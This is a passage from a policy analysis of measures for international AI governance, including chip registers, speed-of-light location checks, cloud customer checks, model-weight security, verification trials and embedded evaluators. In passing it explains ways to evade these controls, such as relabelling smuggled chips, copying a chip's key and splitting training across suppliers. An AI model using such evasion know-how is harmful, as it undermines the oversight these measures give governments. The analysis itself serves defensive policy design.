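Most other governments would have little influence over a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Some are trying to become insiders instead. India, which stayed out of the NPT, signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It is much easier for these countries to promise to help prevent theft and smuggling than to accept limits on their own use of AI.

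China is making a different offer by courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). For a country with few chips, a free model that nobody can switch off may be more valuable than a seat in an organisation it does not control. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect Global South countries to hesitate to trust developed nations with a monopoly, and the same doubt applies to a club that sells access.

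Such countries can't stop a race between the great powers, but they can weaken a non-proliferation regime by hosting data centres for outsiders or refusing to police smuggling. They would probably cooperate only in exchange for dependable access to computing power. The United States is currently making that access less dependable, with licence requirements for some of its partners and Trump's threat to keep American companies' data centres at home.

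## Measures meant to help under every regime

Governments that cannot yet choose a regime can take steps that would be useful under any of the three. Emery-Xu and colleagues list several, including building tracking hardware into chips, checking customers along the supply chain and making small agreements that could grow. They argue that tracking and customer checks would make breakout harder and later inspections less intrusive. They say much less about the drawbacks these steps might have if no regime follows. A no-regret measure must help under non-proliferation, verified limits and an international monopoly, and must also do little harm if none of them is adopted. The second requirement is harder to meet, because most tools for controlling AI can also serve a government that wants to dominate it.

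### Registers of chips

A chip register records the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onward, and its keepers update it whenever a chip is sold, moved or scrapped. Under non-proliferation, it can show where a shipment left its authorised route. Under verified limits, inspectors use it to find which buildings to visit and how many chips to expect. Under a monopoly, it shows whether a country has kept more than its share.

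No international register exists, but governments have begun to collect some of the information one would hold. The American rule of November 2026 lets suppliers send chips to US-owned companies in five high-risk countries without a licence if the suppliers report each month. The reports must include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, any further users, the product, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Governments would still have to compare their records to track a chip across a border under either scheme.

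Starting a chip register early is valuable because the stock of chips grows so quickly. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and a register covers every new chip but none of the old ones. The unregistered share falls to a half after one year, an eighth after three and about 3 per cent after five. Each year of delay doubles the amount of unregistered computing power that inspectors must later account for. Even as the unregistered share falls, a state that hid 100,000 chips before the register began would still have them until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

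The register could also serve as a list of targets for bombers or thieves. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so their owners would lose little by declaring them, but a country with a few small sites would risk more. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way to protect declarations of nuclear warheads that would also suit chips. Each state writes a full list but hands over only a hash of each entry, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. When inspectors choose an entry, the state reveals it, and they check that it produces the hash they already hold. The state cannot rewrite its list, and the other side learns only about the sites it inspects. Inspectors would still need intelligence work to find a site that the state left off the list.

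### Location checks

Smugglers exploit the gap between a chip's registered location and its actual one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Investigators then struggle to reconstruct the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. The non-profit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of chips moving along Southeast Asian trade routes.

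One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

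The method is too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A smuggler might also extract the chip's secret key and install it in a device that answers from Malaysia. Doing this for thousands of chips would be much harder than relabelling boxes.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses an open-source program that customers install on their servers to send data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The tool was optional at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could therefore decline it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise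 in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will add physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped about forty times that number of data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a mild version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and accepted some of their existing security practices as sufficient. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. According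 to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Since either would suffice, a company might comply with better stock-keeping alone. Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

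The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking machines. The Trump administration had not endorsed any of the three bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Only the Chip Security Act could plausibly help under every regime, because the other two are mainly meant to deny China technology. Passing them together will make it harder to persuade China that location checks could one day serve both countries.

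Location checks would deter smuggling under non-proliferation. Under verified limits or an international monopoly, they would show, without a visit, that declared chips had not moved. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, as Eastland notes, although Nvidia now requires it of some customers. In August 2025 Nvidia also objected to remote off-switches, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). Location checks don't require an off-switch, and Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Legislators could keep the two features separate in law.

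Buyers who dislike being tracked might turn to Chinese chips, which no American company can locate. Few could do so while Chinese chips remain scarce and inferior, but more will be able to as China's chip industry improves. Buyers would have less reason to switch if those who accept tracking got licences faster, if each report showed only whether a chip is inside its permitted region, and if several countries ran the servers that check chips' locations.

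### Checks on large customers

A chip's location does not reveal who is renting it, but cloud companies can ask large customers who they are, who owns them and what they intend to do. The companies' billing records already hold much of the other information needed for this kind of monitoring, so Ansari considers it possible now. He describes a proposal by researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to look at the customer's code or data.

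A customer could avoid the warnings by using several suppliers. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours. A customer who split that work evenly among ten suppliers would use 700,000 chip-hours at each, far below a warning threshold of half the total. To detect this, a regulator would have to add up the customer's use across suppliers.

The November rule has made such checks a condition of buying American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects foreign data centres to check whether companies from China or other embargoed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. WilmerHale warns that they may also need to check whether a permitted customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Under the rule, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements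 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so an operator cannot safely ignore strong signs of a violation.

Checks on customers who rent computing power support non-proliferation by stopping outsiders from renting machines they cannot buy. Under verified limits, the checks would show inspectors which customers were approaching the limit. An international laboratory would also need them if it rented out its machines.

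If no regime arrives, though, the United States will have learned a lot about other countries' AI industries, and some customers will have moved to Chinese cloud companies to avoid this scrutiny. A low threshold makes both problems worse. WilmerHale observes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. A better design would apply to every very large customer regardless of nationality, and leave the detailed records with the cloud company unless a warning justified opening them.

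### Protection of model weights

All three regimes fail if thieves can copy the most dangerous models. Non-proliferation no longer confines the models to a club of states. Under verified limits, a state can use a stolen model instead of doing the training that the treaty forbids. An international monopoly loses the lead that justifies it. Even without a regime, governments have good reason to keep such models away from terrorists.

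*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. Developers mostly decide for themselves which level to adopt.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre is a useful defence against model theft. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in under three hours. If the data centre sends customers only text, at 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and four bytes per token, it needs just 0.4 megabytes a second. With outgoing data capped at that rate, a thief who used the entire capacity would need 29 days. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025. Such limits give security staff time to notice a theft over the network,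 but they don't stop an employee with physical access to a disk or protect models that developers choose to publish.

Secrecy can also obstruct outside scrutiny. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A company can protect its weights without silencing its staff, so its rules should state plainly what employees may tell an evaluator. Developers could also include a sealed inspection room when they design a secure data centre, which would be cheaper than weakening its defences later to let inspectors in.

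### Research and trials of verification

Governments can test inspection methods before they agree on what to inspect. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later their governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had left unratified because of doubts about verification. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the dismantling of a warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed state, Britain played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

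Similar trials for AI could use old chips and a worthless model. One team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work, and another would look for it. Ansari found no published study of the false-positive rate when power readings are used to detect AI training, and no systematic test of detection software against people trying to evade it. European, American and British policies on large training runs have relied on developers' own figures, so regulators could practise independent checks at home first.

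Research on chips would also help. One design adds 10,000 security blocks to a chip to count its operations and stop it when its allowance runs out. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. No working prototype exists, and it is hard to make the blocks trustworthy when a government controls the machine.

Inspection requires trained people as well as devices. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created in 1988, trained American inspectors and, as Wasil and colleagues describe, escorted Soviet inspectors around American facilities. A country that had already trained escorts for its data centres could accept inspection sooner and with less fear of espionage.

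Developing and testing verification methods would support safeguards agreements with outsiders, checks between rivals and the search for chips hidden from a monopoly. Trials also teach participants how to cheat, and a method that adversaries understand well enough to trust may be easier to sabotage. But it is better to find a method's weaknesses in an exercise than after signing a treaty. If no agreement follows, the main loss is the money spent.

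The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. A government can support these tools without committing to use them. Without them, an alarmed government might have to choose between an unverifiable promise to slow down and no slowdown. Officials could also use the tools to hold back one company to favour another, so the law should set out who may use them and on what evidence.

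### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the leading American developers signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

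Ordinary evaluators test a finished model by giving it questions and tasks, while embedded ones can also watch training, question staff and investigate why something went wrong. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now have Anthropic's equipment, office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need its permission to publish.

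OpenAI was behind. In an October post that CNBC quotes, the company said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic already ran a joint business with Accenture, its first named partner. In an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Independent evaluators also have limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

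Embedded evaluators would be most useful against accidents, which counting chips does not detect. They could warn the other members of a club, advise an inspectorate on permits or report a near miss that an international laboratory wanted to hide. Their findings would reassure foreign governments only if those governments trusted the evaluators, and Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states might prefer to have their firms monitored by a third party that is accountable to others, because its reports would be more credible.

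Weak evaluation can be worse than none if it persuades officials that no law is necessary. A public body could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from an industry levy. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see, all of which a law could guarantee.

### Small groups that grow

A few countries can start an agreement and admit others later. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that talks between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually produced the NPT, which now has about 190 parties. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members and now has 40, including two regional organisations.

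The task force writes standards, and its members send experts to assess one another's laws and enforcement. It publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries more cautiously, so a listed country can lose foreign investment even if nobody formally punishes it. China and Russia joined years after the task force was founded, and the members suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine.

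Part of this method would transfer to AI. A few countries that make or use chips could agree on common customer checks, inspect one another's data centres and publish the results. Cloud companies and insurers might then be wary of countries that failed the inspections. The method is less applicable to military work, because an army that trains its own models can do without a foreign bank or cloud company.

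A small group can support any of the regimes, as an early version of a club, a trial of mutual inspection or the founding membership of an international laboratory. It can also become an alliance against whoever was left out. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration already cooperate against theft and smuggling without China. To let the group grow, they could publish entry conditions that China could meet, while Washington and Beijing build on the incident channel they have announced. Expansion was easier for the task force on money laundering, since hardly any government openly defends money laundering, whereas many want advanced AI.

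### When better control helps only the leader

Most of these measures currently depend on American companies or American law. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, which uses it to help customers answer American inspectors. Customer checks target companies from countries under an American embargo. If countries reach no agreement, these measures will have helped the United States towards dominance, because it will know much more about other countries' chips than they know about American ones, and its models will be harder to copy.

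Other governments decide whether to cooperate, and they will resist tools that monitor only them. American officials might still see no reason to regret using such tools, and they can fairly argue that waiting for a shared system would leave smugglers and thieves unopposed. To encourage cooperation, Washington could publish comparable information about data centres at home, give partners access to the shared records and promise a reliable supply of chips to buyers who comply. Expiry dates on emergency controls would also help, by forcing Congress to decide whether each control still served its purpose.

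| Measure | Non-proliferation | Verified limits | International monopoly | Harm if no regime arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers** | Show where shipments go astray | Tell inspectors where to look | Reveal excess national stocks | Target list, advantage to the leader | Pass if states protect locations and share access |
| **Location checks** | Deter smuggling | Show that declared chips stay put | Warn of chips leaving the laboratory | Buyers switch to untracked chips | Pass if they have no off-switch and reveal little |
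| **Customer checks** | Stop outsiders renting chips | Flag customers near the ceiling | Control use of rented machines | Commercial surveillance | Pass if limited to very large customers of any nationality |
| **Weight protection** | Keeps models inside the club | Stops states skipping forbidden training | Guards the only leading models | Secrecy, unless staff may speak to evaluators | Passes |
| **Verification trials** | Improve checks on outsiders | Make limits possible | Help find hidden chips | Some wasted money | Pass |
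| **Embedded evaluators** | Warn members of accidents | Inform decisions on permits | Expose concealed accidents | False reassurance | Pass if independent and free to publish |
| **Small groups** | Start a club | Test mutual inspection | Supply founding members | A hostile bloc | Pass if outsiders have a real way in |
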